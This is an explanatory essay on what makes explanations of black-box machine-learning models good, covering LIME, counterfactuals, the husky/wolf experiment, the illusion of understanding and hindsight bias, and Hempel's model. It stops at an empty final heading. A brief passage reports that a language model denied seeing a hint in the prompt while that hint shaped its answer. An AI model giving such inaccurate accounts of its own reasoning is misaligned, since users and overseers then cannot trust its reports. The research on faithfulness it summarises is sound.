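# What makes an explanation of a black-box model's output a good one

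## Black-box models and the kinds of explanation offered for them

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, and some hospitals use them to diagnose retinal disease. The most capable models today are neural networks, and the people who build them usually cannot say why they gave a particular output. The field of explainable AI tries to supply those reasons. Its explanations include highlighted photographs, lists of weighted words, paragraphs of prose and wiring diagrams, and researchers disagree about what any of these must achieve to count as a good explanation. United States credit regulation also requires a lender who refuses an application to disclose the principal reasons and accurately describe the factors it scored (quoted in Broniatowski, 2021,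 *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*).

### Why reading the weights is not enough

A neural network is a long calculation. For example, a photograph enters as a list of numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The results feed the next layer, and this repeats until the last layer produces a score for each possible answer, such as "cat" or "dog". The weights usually start random. During training, an algorithm compares the network's answers with the right ones, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller, and repeats this over many examples. Developers choose the arrangement of layers, the training algorithm and the data, but not the weights,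 so they only partly determine how the network solves its problem (Zednik, 2019, *Solving the Black Box Problem*).

A black-box model is one whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose route from one to the other they cannot follow, even when every parameter is available. A company may also keep its weights secret, but publishing them would not solve this problem. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that anyone can then inspect every weight and operation of the trained network. Yet neither they nor anyone they knew felt able to say how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

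Networks are hard to explain partly because they have millions of weights, few of which matter much alone. The weights also interact. A unit that outputs zero for one photograph blocks everything that feeds into it, but it may let everything through for the next, so nobody can say what one weight does without knowing what the others are doing. The things a person would mention in an explanation, such as an ear or a snout, aren't stored in single weights either. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single units respond to several kinds of feature at once, which undermines researchers' earlier hope of labelling a network unit by unit. A network may also learn a method no person would have thought of. The paper cites a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2) using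 Fourier transforms, a technique for breaking signals into waves. Researchers worked out the network's method only afterwards.

Lillicrap and Kording suspected a deeper obstacle, which is that some tasks may have no short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparably short list for Go, despite a long history of instructional books. Recognising objects may be more like Go, because the world is full of particulars that do not follow from anything simpler, such as that balloons are rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. If so, any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind will leave out most of the network.

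A network can consist of twenty thousand numbers without being a black box. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, write out the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout, without any training. An earlier network that Astra wrote for the same game had 20,486 weights, of which only 815 were not zero. The team then gave the weights of one such network to two language models, which were not allowed to run it. Each translated it into an ordinary program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The explanation is short. Two units detect the ball's direction, another four calculate where it will come down after bouncing off the walls, and the second layer sends the paddle to that spot. The bricks don't affect the network's moves.

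Networks produced by ordinary training have been harder to interpret. When the same team trained networks on games of their own, Astra could reconstruct the layout of the board from the weights but mostly missed how the game worked. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it concluded that the player collects a mole by stepping on it, but the player has to stand there and whack. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of some small image classifiers, about 125,000 numbers each. The model did local arithmetic accurately, but Ahmed found no sign that it traced the computation from input to output. It mistook a classifier of satellite photographs for a classifier of animals, and gave the name "frog" to an output favoured by a feature that fires most on trees. Both studies were quick (one was a three-day sprint,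 the other mostly single runs), and later models may well do better. For now, though, full access to the weights is not enough to explain an output, even for a model that can work through far more numbers than a person would.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks are perfectly explainable by the standards philosophers of science already use. On one of those standards, to explain something is to deduce it from premises that include a law or something like one, and adding premises never makes a valid deduction invalid. By this standard, a printout of every multiplication behind a label would explain the label. They say complexity damages understanding instead. This seems right about the word "explanation", but the difficulty remains, because people who ask for an explanation want understanding. They want to grasp what the output really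 depends on, which they could show by answering new questions about the model correctly. How much they need to grasp varies. Zednik, following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, treats opacity as relative to a person, so a system can be opaque to a loan applicant and much less so to the engineer who maintains it.

### What there is to explain

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum, and with machine-learning models people often have different ones in mind without noticing. A bank might use a model that estimates a loan applicant's risk from income, age and home address. An applicant the bank has turned down wants to know why she got her score, which is a single output. A regulator is more likely to ask about a pattern in the outputs, such as why applicants from one district tend to score badly. Sharkey and colleagues connect these questions with separate strands of research,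 one that grew up around "Why did my model make this particular decision?" and another around "How did my model solve this general class of problems?"

One can also ask how training produced the model. Lillicrap and Kording think people understand this part best, because the training recipe is short and an engineer can vary it and see what happens. Training can still have unexpected results. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts how a researcher discovered "grokking" by forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. For a long time the network had seemed only to memorise its training examples, but then it abruptly began to get new examples right. In such cases, the network's internal complexity typically falls at the same time.

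People can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. For example, "The bank trained the model on biased records" may correctly explain where a pattern came from, but the applicant cannot tell from it whether the bias affected her result.

### The kinds of explanation on offer

Feature attribution, probably the most familiar kind of explanation, scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) illustrate it in *Why Should I Trust You?* with a model that predicts flu. The explanation shows a doctor that the patient's sneezing and headache counted towards the prediction and that the absence of fatigue counted against it. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, presents the prediction as the sum of a baseline value and a positive or negative contribution from each feature.

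A surrogate model is a second, simpler model that someone fits to imitate the black box, so that people can read the simple one instead. Ribeiro and colleagues' own method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), uses a surrogate to produce an attribution. It does not try to imitate the whole black box, only its behaviour in the neighbourhood of one input. For a photograph it goes roughly like this:

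1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and describe it by a row of ones and zeros, one for each patch, where 1 means that the patch is visible and 0 that it is greyed out.
2. Make many variants by greying out patches at random, run the black box on each, and record the probability it gives to the label in question.
3. Give each variant a weight according to how close it is to the original.
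4. Fit a linear model to these records, using no more than a fixed number of patches, and show the user the patches with positive coefficients.

In symbols, LIME picks the linear model $g$ that makes this total as small as possible:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\bigl(f(z_i) - g(z_i')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the black box, $N$ is the number of variants, $z_i$ is one of them, and $z_i'$ is its row of ones and zeros. The squared bracket is the surrogate's error on that variant, and the weight $w_i$ is smaller for variants further from the original. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity. In the paper, it is infinite once the surrogate uses more than the permitted number of features.

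LIME does not need access to the inside of $f$, so it works on any classifier. However, its surrogate cannot express every kind of behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no list of image patches could explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". And if $f$ is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear model will fit it well there.

LIME can still reveal problems that don't show up in accuracy figures. One text classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On pages from religious and atheist websites, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%.

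Counterfactual explanations deliberately leave out the model's internal workings. A loan applicant might learn, for example, that the bank would have approved her loan if her income had been £4,000 higher. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which proposed these explanations, assessed them as a way to help people understand, contest or alter automated decisions. They are useful to someone who wants the loan, but Kästner and Crook object in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that neither LIME nor counterfactuals let people learn how the system works as a whole or predict what it will do in unfamiliar circumstances.

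An easier option with a language model is to ask it why it gave an output. The account it gives in words is called a self-explanation. People often treat the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, as a self-explanation too. Researchers dispute whether either accurately describes the process that produced the answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases from earlier work in which a hint in the prompt demonstrably shaped the answer while the model wrote "I don't see any hints in this question". *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that asking for an explanation may change the decision. In support of self-explanations, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that they help other models predict what the explained model will do.

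Mechanistic explanations come from studying a network's internal parts and how they work together, and Kästner and Crook think the field should aim for them. Their example is CLIP, an image model that classified an apple as a phone when researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. A feature attribution would correctly highlight the label, but it would not explain why the label outweighed the apple. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found units that respond to both images and text, which made it easy to predict how the model would respond to written labels in other pictures. This kind of work is slow, and it sometimes still requires a stand-in for the original model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues follow a language model's computation step by step, but they do so in a "replacement model", which replaces parts of the original with more readable components trained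 to approximate them.

### The husky and the wolf

A small experiment from the LIME paper is useful here because the researchers knew the right explanation beforehand, which is almost never the case with real systems. The experiment is ten years old and uses a toy classifier, which they deliberately made bad. They chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a simple linear classifier on features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow, or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

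This example has three distinct things to explain. The model labelled this husky a wolf because the dog was standing in snow. Across photographs, the model answers "wolf" when the lower edge is pale. Training led to that pattern because of the pictures Ribeiro and colleagues picked.

The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, eight of which were correct. The classifier mistook one husky in snow for a wolf and one wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again. Three evaluators decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

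Ten of the 27 students trusted the classifier before seeing the explanations, and three did afterwards. The number who named snow as something the classifier might be using rose from 12 to 25. The first 12 had all offered other guesses too, and Ribeiro and colleagues report that the students were much more certain about snow after seeing the explanations.

These changes are large for such a small group. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look, though probably not most of it. It also helped that anybody could recognise the flaw once it was highlighted. In the same paper's explanation of why Inception mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, the fretboard is highlighted. Ribeiro and colleagues say this kind of explanation enhances trust because it shows that the network is not behaving unreasonably.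 Nobody had planted the answer in that case, and the explanation is persuasive because a person might also have relied on the fretboard.

No one asked the students to predict what the classifier would do with a new photograph, either. If it showed a husky on pale sand, a student who had learned "it looks for snow" would expect "husky", but the classifier also responded to light backgrounds and might well have answered "wolf". The students came away surer that the classifier looked for snow, which was close to the truth, but it is unclear whether the explanations gave them more than a feeling of understanding.

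## The feeling of understanding and how far it can be trusted

The feeling of understanding is the sense of satisfaction or clarity that an explanation gives, whether or not the explanation is correct. People easily mistake it for understanding itself. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, Ylikoski (2009) follows Wittgenstein in treating understanding as an ability. Someone who understands a machine can predict what it will do next and what it would have done if something had been different, and she may be able to repair it. The more of this she can do, the better she understands the machine. The feeling tends to arrive all at once ("Now I got it!"), and she can have it without any of these abilities or lack it despite having them all.

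Someone who receives an explanation notices the feeling of understanding immediately, but she has to do some work to find out whether she has the ability. If she skips that work, she has only the feeling to go on, so it matters how reliably the feeling indicates the ability.

### Trout's argument

Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that it is a very poor sign. His argument goes roughly like this:

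1. Scientists and laypeople take the feeling as a cue that an explanation is good, and often stop looking for a better one once they have it.
2. The cue is worth following only if the feeling tends to go with accurate explanations.
3. In many cases the feeling comes from overconfidence and from hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome more predictable once one knows it. Both biases operate whether or not the explanation is true.
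4. So the feeling alone gives no reason to think that an explanation is correct.

Trout supports the first premise mostly with remarks by philosophers and scientists. C. S. Peirce compared accepting an explanation to turning a key in a lock. James Watson wrote that a structure as pretty as his and Crick's model of DNA "just had to exist". Trout acknowledges that few philosophers define a good explanation by the feeling. Most define it by something that does not depend on anyone's psychology, such as its logical form or the causes it identifies. But he thinks they still rely on the feeling when they judge whether an explanation fits.

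He takes his counterexamples from the history of science. Alchemists, he says, surely felt that they understood, and one of them, Paracelsus, claimed to have cured leprosy, cancer and every kind of internal disease with his "Universal Medicine". The physician Galen attributed melancholy to black bile. Ptolemy thought it clearly established that the earth was in the middle of the universe, so he called it "idle to seek for causes" of heavy objects moving towards the earth. Yet Darwin also found his explanation of the origin of species "so satisfactory", and in 1913 Jean Perrin thought the evidence for molecules was nearly certain. Darwin and Perrin were right, but as far as anyone can tell, their satisfaction felt much like Galen's.

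These cases show that the feeling of understanding is not sufficient for a good explanation, but not how often it misleads. Trout believes that people have had more counterfeit than genuine experiences of understanding, but he doesn't count them, and famous errors would be a poor sample. Perrin also had better evidence than the feeling, since very different methods had all given the same figure. That agreement struck him, but anyone could check it without sharing his wonder.

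Trout denies that the feeling is necessary, either. He cites experiments in which people spend several days listening to words spoken by different speakers and later have to pick those words out from new ones. They are faster and make fewer mistakes when the original speakers say the words, although they never noticed that they were learning voices. Trout counts this as a form of understanding, though it seems a thin one, since these people could not explain anything about the voices. His general point holds without this example, because a biologist may accept a correct explanation from quantum chemistry on good authority and feel that she understands none of it.

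Trout cites a 1977 study of overconfidence in which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people about the most frequent causes of death in the United States and had them give odds that their answers were right. When participants gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right 99% of the time but were right only 73%. When they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right between 85% and 90% of the time. According to Trout, physicists and economists show the same bias in their own disciplines.

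These figures support Trout's third premise but also weaken his conclusion. The participants were far too confident, but they were right more often when they were more confident. A feeling can count as evidence without being reliable. It only has to be more common with good explanations than with bad ones. Writing $F$ for the feeling:

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid F)}{P(\text{bad}\mid F)}=\frac{P(F\mid\text{good})}{P(F\mid\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}$$

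Trout needs the first fraction on the right to be about 1, so that the feeling does not change the odds. His evidence shows only that the fraction is smaller than people suppose. If, to use invented numbers, people get the feeling from 90% of good explanations and 60% of bad ones, the fraction is 1.5. If half of all explanations are good, having the feeling then raises the chance that this one is good from 50% to 60%. If only one in ten is good, it raises the chance from 10% to about 14%. The feeling is therefore some evidence, but far weaker evidence than it seems to the person who has it.

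Ylikoski has a different complaint, that Trout cites no studies of explanation. Trout relies instead on the finding that people generally tend to be overconfident, and some psychologists have criticised the theory and methods behind it. If they are right, the third premise is in doubt.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, psychologists at Yale, published more direct evidence in the same year as Trout's paper. They found that people tend to think they can explain how something works until they are asked to do it, and they called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

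Rozenblit and Keil first taught people to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. The participants then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote out step by step how four of these worked, and rated again how well they had understood them at the start. Next they tried to answer a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and rated their original understanding again. Finally, they read an expert's explanation and gave one more rating of their original understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) and Ylikoski both describe this procedure.

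The ratings fell as people went through these stages, and many were shocked by their own ignorance. Gaviria and Corredor cite an effect size of $d = 0.49$, which other researchers calculated from the second and third studies. This is a moderate drop of about half a standard deviation, and most participants still thought they understood something. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average rating afterwards would be near the 31st percentile of the earlier ones.

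People are fairly accurate about how well they know facts such as capital cities, procedures such as cooking pasta, and the plots of films, but much less accurate about how well they can explain things. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, confirm this contrast in adults and also found the illusion in experiments with 48 children in each of three school grades. General overconfidence would not produce this contrast, so the illusion seems to be related to explanation in particular.

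Keil suggested several reasons why people overestimate how well they understand the way things work. Much of a zipper's mechanism is visible, so a person who can see it may think she has the mechanism in her head. She may know what a car's brakes do and assume she also knows how they do it. An explanation has no obvious end point against which she could test herself, and she rarely has to give one, so she rarely finds out that she can't. People can probably judge their knowledge of capital cities more accurately because a name either comes to mind or doesn't.

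Everyday language encourages the mistake about the brakes. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of a person struggling to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker. She may ask "How does this work?", but she wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. Similarly, someone who has learned that the husky classifier relies on snow may feel that she also knows how it detects snow.

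It is less clear what the drop in ratings measures. The usual interpretation is that people notice particular gaps while writing. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, tested this by having 240 people rate their understanding of six devices, explain one of them, and then rate all six again. The ratings also fell for the devices that people had not explained. In further experiments the effect extended to quite different subjects, and people who had tried to explain a zipper reported knowing less about how snow forms. The last two experiments included a control group who copied out a text instead of explaining anything, which matters because people often give lower ratings the second time anyway. Writing an explanation seems to make people humbler in general, but that doesn't mean it shows them exactly what they don't know.

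*Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty* took a more direct approach, comparing what people in an international survey claimed they could explain with what they got right. More than 70% of respondents said that they could explain climate change. Given three options for each, only 41% picked both the definition and the explanation that scientists most widely accept, and picking an explanation from a list is easier than giving one. The gap was much smaller for healthy nutrition. Over 70% said that they could explain it, and at least 63% chose correctly. The feeling of understanding evidently matches knowledge better on some topics than others.

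### How the feeling arises without understanding

The experiments so far show that people can be too confident about knowledge they already had. An explanation can also create a feeling of understanding without improving understanding. Laukkonen and colleagues (2020) report in *The Dark Side of Eureka* that artificially induced "aha" moments make facts feel true. If so, people can mistake a feeling caused by something else for a sign that a claim is true.

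The wording of an explanation may have a similar effect. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, list several ways researchers can fool themselves. For example, a statement that is true by definition can sound like an insight if it describes a thing in terms of its parts. Someone who has studied the anatomy of the hippocampus, a part of the brain necessary for forming memories, may believe that she understands how memories form. An equivalent for a neural network would be "The network answered 'wolf' because its wolf unit fired". This sounds like a mechanism, but unless somebody also knows what makes that unit fire, it adds very little to the fact that the network answered "wolf".

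Simplicity is another source of the feeling of understanding. *The Flatland Fallacy*, a paper about research in psychology, describes a "folk understanding bias" in which simplistic explanations make people feel that they understand complex phenomena. This is a particular problem with large neural networks, because leaving out details to make an explanation readable may also make it feel complete.

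Just constructing an explanation can raise confidence in it. Ylikoski cites psychologists' work on an "explanation effect", in which people consider an event much more probable once they have a story about why it would happen. When someone explains a hypothesis, she has to treat it as true for a while, and afterwards she believes it more firmly. A researcher who works out a detailed account of a model's behaviour could therefore become surer of it without collecting any new evidence.

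An explanation that only feels right does further damage if people stop inquiring. Trout suggests that once an explanation feels settled, people no longer consider alternatives. Ptolemy, for example, used his certainty about the earth's position as a reason not to look for other causes. Shiffrin and colleagues agree that a plausible and satisfying explanation can discourage scientists from looking deeper, even when they know it is incomplete. An unsatisfying wrong explanation would do less harm, because people would keep looking.

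### Whether scientists are any better

Ylikoski argues that scientists are subject to the same illusion. He presents this as a hypothesis, having found little relevant research, but his reasons are sensible. Scientists have the same minds as everyone else. Their journals give detailed instructions for reporting data and methods but none for presenting explanations, which often end up half-stated in the discussion section. A scientist working on an open problem can't check her answer against an expert's, as Keil's participants could. She also has to rely on colleagues in other specialities, who have reasons to exaggerate how much they understand, and she is rarely competent to judge whether they do.

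One of the sources Ylikoski lists for the illusion applies closely to explanations of black-box models. A scientist may spend years learning the mathematics of a theory and then mistake her grasp of the theory for a grasp of the thing it describes. This mistake is easy to make with surrogate models, because someone can understand every coefficient of a linear surrogate and still know little about the network it imitates. She can show that she understands the surrogate by working out what follows from it, but this shows that she understands the network only if her conclusions are also true of the network.

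The nearest thing to experimental evidence about scientists comes from people with degrees. According to Gaviria and Corredor, Fisher and Keil found that graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own training, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. Graduates are not working scientists, and people may simply expect more of themselves in their own subject. Still, the result suggests that training alone does not remove the illusion of understanding, and may make it worse where people consider themselves experts.

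Shiffrin and colleagues give an example from the 1690s, when somebody asked Isaac Newton which of three outcomes with dice was the most probable. Newton calculated the answer correctly, but his explanation in words of why it was right was wrong, and would have given wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem. They take this as a warning about models that predict well, including ChatGPT, because good predictions make people think they understand why the model works.

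Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, replies that scientists need not be under an illusion just because their explanations are incomplete. Every explanation is incomplete, and scientists who try to falsify their theories treat them as provisional. He recommends preregistration, in which researchers commit to a prediction and an analysis before they see the data, and formal modelling, which forces them to be precise. Both should help, but formal work was not enough for Newton, who attached a bad explanation to a sound calculation.

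### When the feeling is evidence

Some writers defend the feeling of understanding. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, whom Trout mentions in a footnote, likened the satisfaction of an explanation to orgasm. The comparison makes sense if the feeling is a reward that keeps people looking for explanations, and Ylikoski cites her work to support the idea that satisfying curiosity is highly rewarding and motivates people to learn. On this view, the feeling could be useful overall even if it often accompanies a wrong answer, but that is little reason to trust it in a particular case. If people enjoy false explanations as much as true ones, the reward will encourage them to look for either.

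Keil defends the feeling of understanding as a guide to when to stop looking for explanations. Nobody has time to understand everything fully, so people need some signal, even an unreliable one, that they know enough for their purposes. The absence of the feeling is useful too, because a person who feels lost can sensibly leave the machine alone. Trout worries about this same stopping rule. Whether it helps or harms depends on what happens when someone stops too early. A driver can wrongly think she understands her brakes and usually come to no harm, because she only needs to press the pedal, but a bank that makes this mistake about its lending model may give applicants false reasons for refusing them.

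Ylikoski, citing Stephen Grimm, gives the feeling a more modest role as a fallible indicator of understanding. Drawing on Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks's idea of intelligibility, he also argues that when scientists can reach a phenomenon only through a theory, they must find the theory intelligible before they can understand the phenomenon. This seems right, and it explains why people need explanations they can follow. But it doesn't make the feeling evidence of truth, since people can find false and outdated theories intelligible.

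The feeling of understanding is sometimes reliable. Laukkonen and colleagues reported in 2021 that "aha" experiences predict correct solutions to problems. This is compatible with their earlier finding that an induced "aha" makes facts feel true. A person may have good reason to trust the feeling after solving a problem herself, and then mistakenly trust a similar feeling that has another cause.

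We should expect the feeling of understanding to be informative mainly when people get feedback. Trout concedes in a footnote that Arkes and colleagues eliminated overconfidence by repeatedly giving people carefully prepared feedback, but he dismisses the result because scientists rarely get such feedback on their explanations. In his best example of what happens without feedback, employers and admissions officers who interview applicants without a fixed structure predict later performance worse than a simple statistical rule that ignores the interviews. They keep trusting their impressions, partly because they never learn how the people they rejected would have done.

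The feedback has to include failures. Trout notes that someone learning to tell gazelles from ibis must normally see some animals that are not gazelles. Likewise, a person who tries out her explanation only where it works will gain confidence without learning where it fails. She also needs practice in giving explanations, since part of the illusion seems to come from how rarely people explain things. Even so, feedback and practice may not make the feeling more accurate. Ylikoski knew of no studies on whether better explanatory practices do, and research on reading suggests that it is hard to train people to judge how well they have understood a text. Until there is evidence otherwise, it seems safest to trust the feeling only on the kinds of questions where one has made predictions before and found out which were wrong.

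Such feedback is easier to get for a machine-learning model than for most things that scientists explain. Darwin, for example, could not rerun the origin of species to test his account of it. Anyone who can run an image classifier and feels sure how it works can write down the label it will give a new photograph, then check.

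## Explaining an outcome by showing that it was inevitable

People usually ask for an explanation after they have seen the output. A loan applicant, for example, already knows that the bank's model turned her down. She seems to want to see that, given her application and how the model works, it had to reject her. This suggests the simple view that explaining an outcome means showing that it was inevitable.

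The view has two versions. In the psychological version, a person has an explanation once she is convinced that the outcome had to happen. In the objective version, laws and circumstances explain an outcome if it follows from them, whatever anyone believes. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, who rejected the objective version, called it the modal conception of explanation because it concerns what had to happen.

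It is hard to find anyone who defends the psychological version as a definition, and the writers who come closest to stating it are criticizing it. The historian Georges Florovsky wrote that looking back on events gives us the impression that "it really could not have happened otherwise". R. H. Tawney thought that historians create this impression by giving prominence to the forces that won and pushing the losers into the background. But people can rely on a test they would never defend. Anyone who stops looking for explanations once an outcome seems inevitable is using this one, much like the scientists in Trout's account who stop once an explanation feels right.

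### Hindsight experiments

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes a simple way to study the impression that an outcome was inevitable. Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage described advantages on both sides. For example, there were only about 12,000 Gurkhas, but they were brave and knew how to use the mountains. One group read only this passage. Four other groups read it with a final sentence that gave each group a different ending. Everybody then estimated, based on the passage, how probable each of the four endings had been. One run had 20 students in each group.

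| Ending | Estimate by students told no ending | Estimate by students told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Since the endings exclude one another, their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. The estimates of the students who knew no ending add up to almost exactly 100%, but the other four groups' estimates for the ending each had read add up to 170.6%. Fischhoff repeated the experiment with different students and three more events, including a near-riot in Atlanta. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read an ending thought it more probable than students who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

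The students' beliefs about who had won also affected which facts they considered relevant. One fact in the passage was that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In a second run with the same war, students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. The students seem to have reinterpreted the events to fit the outcome they believed.

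Three of the four endings were false, so some students were making sense of a Gurkha victory that never happened. Fischhoff distributed the questionnaires at random, so the same students would presumably have made just as much sense of a British victory if he had given them a different sheet. Being convinced that an outcome was inevitable can't be what makes something an explanation, because people can be convinced of this so easily about either outcome.

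Only 2.1% of the students who had read an ending gave it a probability of 100%, and those who had read about a peace settlement still thought a British victory slightly more likely. A defender of the psychological version could fairly object that these students were not really convinced. But reading an ending made students think it more likely whether it was true or false, and there is no obvious reason why a more persuasive story should favour the truth.

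It is also reasonable to learn from an outcome. Someone who knows of four very similar wars, two of which the Gurkhas won, should raise her estimate of their chances in such a war when she hears of another Gurkha victory. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* reports that hindsight bias can occur together with better estimates about new objects, so part of the bias may be a by-product of real learning. But people overestimate how much they would have known without the outcome. When Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they had not known the ending, their estimates for it were still 9.2 points too high on average. A later paper, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, is a little more encouraging. People who first judged an outcome in hindsight gave it 58.85%, and lowered this to 49.22% when asked to judge it in foresight.

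Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's 1975 paper have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a medium-sized effect ($d = 0.60$). But Pinto (2024) found no significant difference, and Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, also failed to reproduce the original result. Hindsight bias is probably real, because many other studies have found it, but its size evidently varies a lot with the materials and the people.

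The review *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) divides the bias into three components. People may misremember what they predicted (memory distortion), believe that nothing else could have happened (inevitability), or believe that they could have predicted the outcome (foreseeability). A person can have one without the others. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people remembered their earlier expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, but rated the outcome as less inevitable and less foreseeable than they had before they knew it.

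The psychological version of the view depends on the feeling of inevitability. According to Roese and Vohs, this feeling comes mainly from making sense of the outcome, and the better the story, the stronger the bias. Even a surprising outcome can increase the bias if people find a coherent explanation for it. They cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people can see many causes and many possible results when they look ahead, but when they look back they fix on the one result they know about and try to connect it to one cause. The outcome therefore feels inevitable partly because they have left out the other causes and possible results.

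If that is right, an explanation should make an outcome seem more obvious whether or not the outcome is real. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1995 study in which Wong found this. Her participants read about 12 studies of teaching methods, each with either its true result or the opposite, and rated the results as more obvious when they came with an explanation. The paper also describes a 1980 experiment in which people explained data showing that risk-taking makes someone either a better or a worse firefighter. Both groups still believed what they had explained after learning that the data were fake.

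In Munnich and colleagues' own experiments, however, reading an explanation of a study's results did not reliably make them less surprising or make people more confident that the study would replicate. Two groups, 112 online workers and then 166 psychology students, read short descriptions of four studies. Some participants learned no results, some learned the results, and some also read an explanation of them. Among the students, those who read an explanation were, if anything, slightly more surprised than those who learned no results.

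These null results don't refute Wong's, because all of Munnich's participants had to explain, before giving any of these ratings, how the study could have come out differently. Munnich and colleagues suggest that this removed the bias. Roese and Vohs report the same remedy from other research, in which physicians who gave a reason for each of several possible diagnoses showed less hindsight bias about the correct one. Roese and Vohs recommend no more than two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of a tenth take the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were implausible.

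Someone reading about a refused loan is in much the same position as Fischhoff's students. She looks at the application, sees a short employment record, and the refusal makes sense. If the model had approved the loan, she would have noticed the steady income instead. Before she trusts her explanation, she should try to write an equally good one for an approval. If she can, she has learned very little about the model from the first one.

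### Hempel's model

The objective version does better here, because the passage about the Gurkha war does not entail any of its four endings, however natural one of them feels. Its most influential form is the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"), which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* sets it out, an explanation is an argument that meets these conditions:

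1. The explanandum follows logically from the premises.
2. The premises include at least one law of nature, and the argument would be invalid without it.
3. The premises are true.

For example, one can deduce where Mars will be next year from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and the planet's present position and velocity. The second condition excludes coincidences. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" can help explain why a particular gas expanded, but "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald" can't explain why one of them is bald, even if it is true. Hempel never found a satisfactory way to distinguish laws from true generalizations of this kind, and philosophers still disagree about how to do it.

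Hempel thought that such an argument produces understanding by showing that the phenomenon "was to be expected", meaning that anyone who had known the premises beforehand should have expected it. This is weaker than saying that it had to happen. He took laws to be regularities without exceptions and was wary of any further talk about what must be so.

Many scientific laws give only probabilities, so Hempel added a statistical version in which the premises make the outcome highly probable. If most people with a streptococcus infection recover after taking penicillin, and Jones had the infection and took penicillin, then these facts explain his recovery. If fewer than half recover, the fact that Jones took penicillin does not explain his recovery.

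### Why expectability is neither sufficient nor necessary

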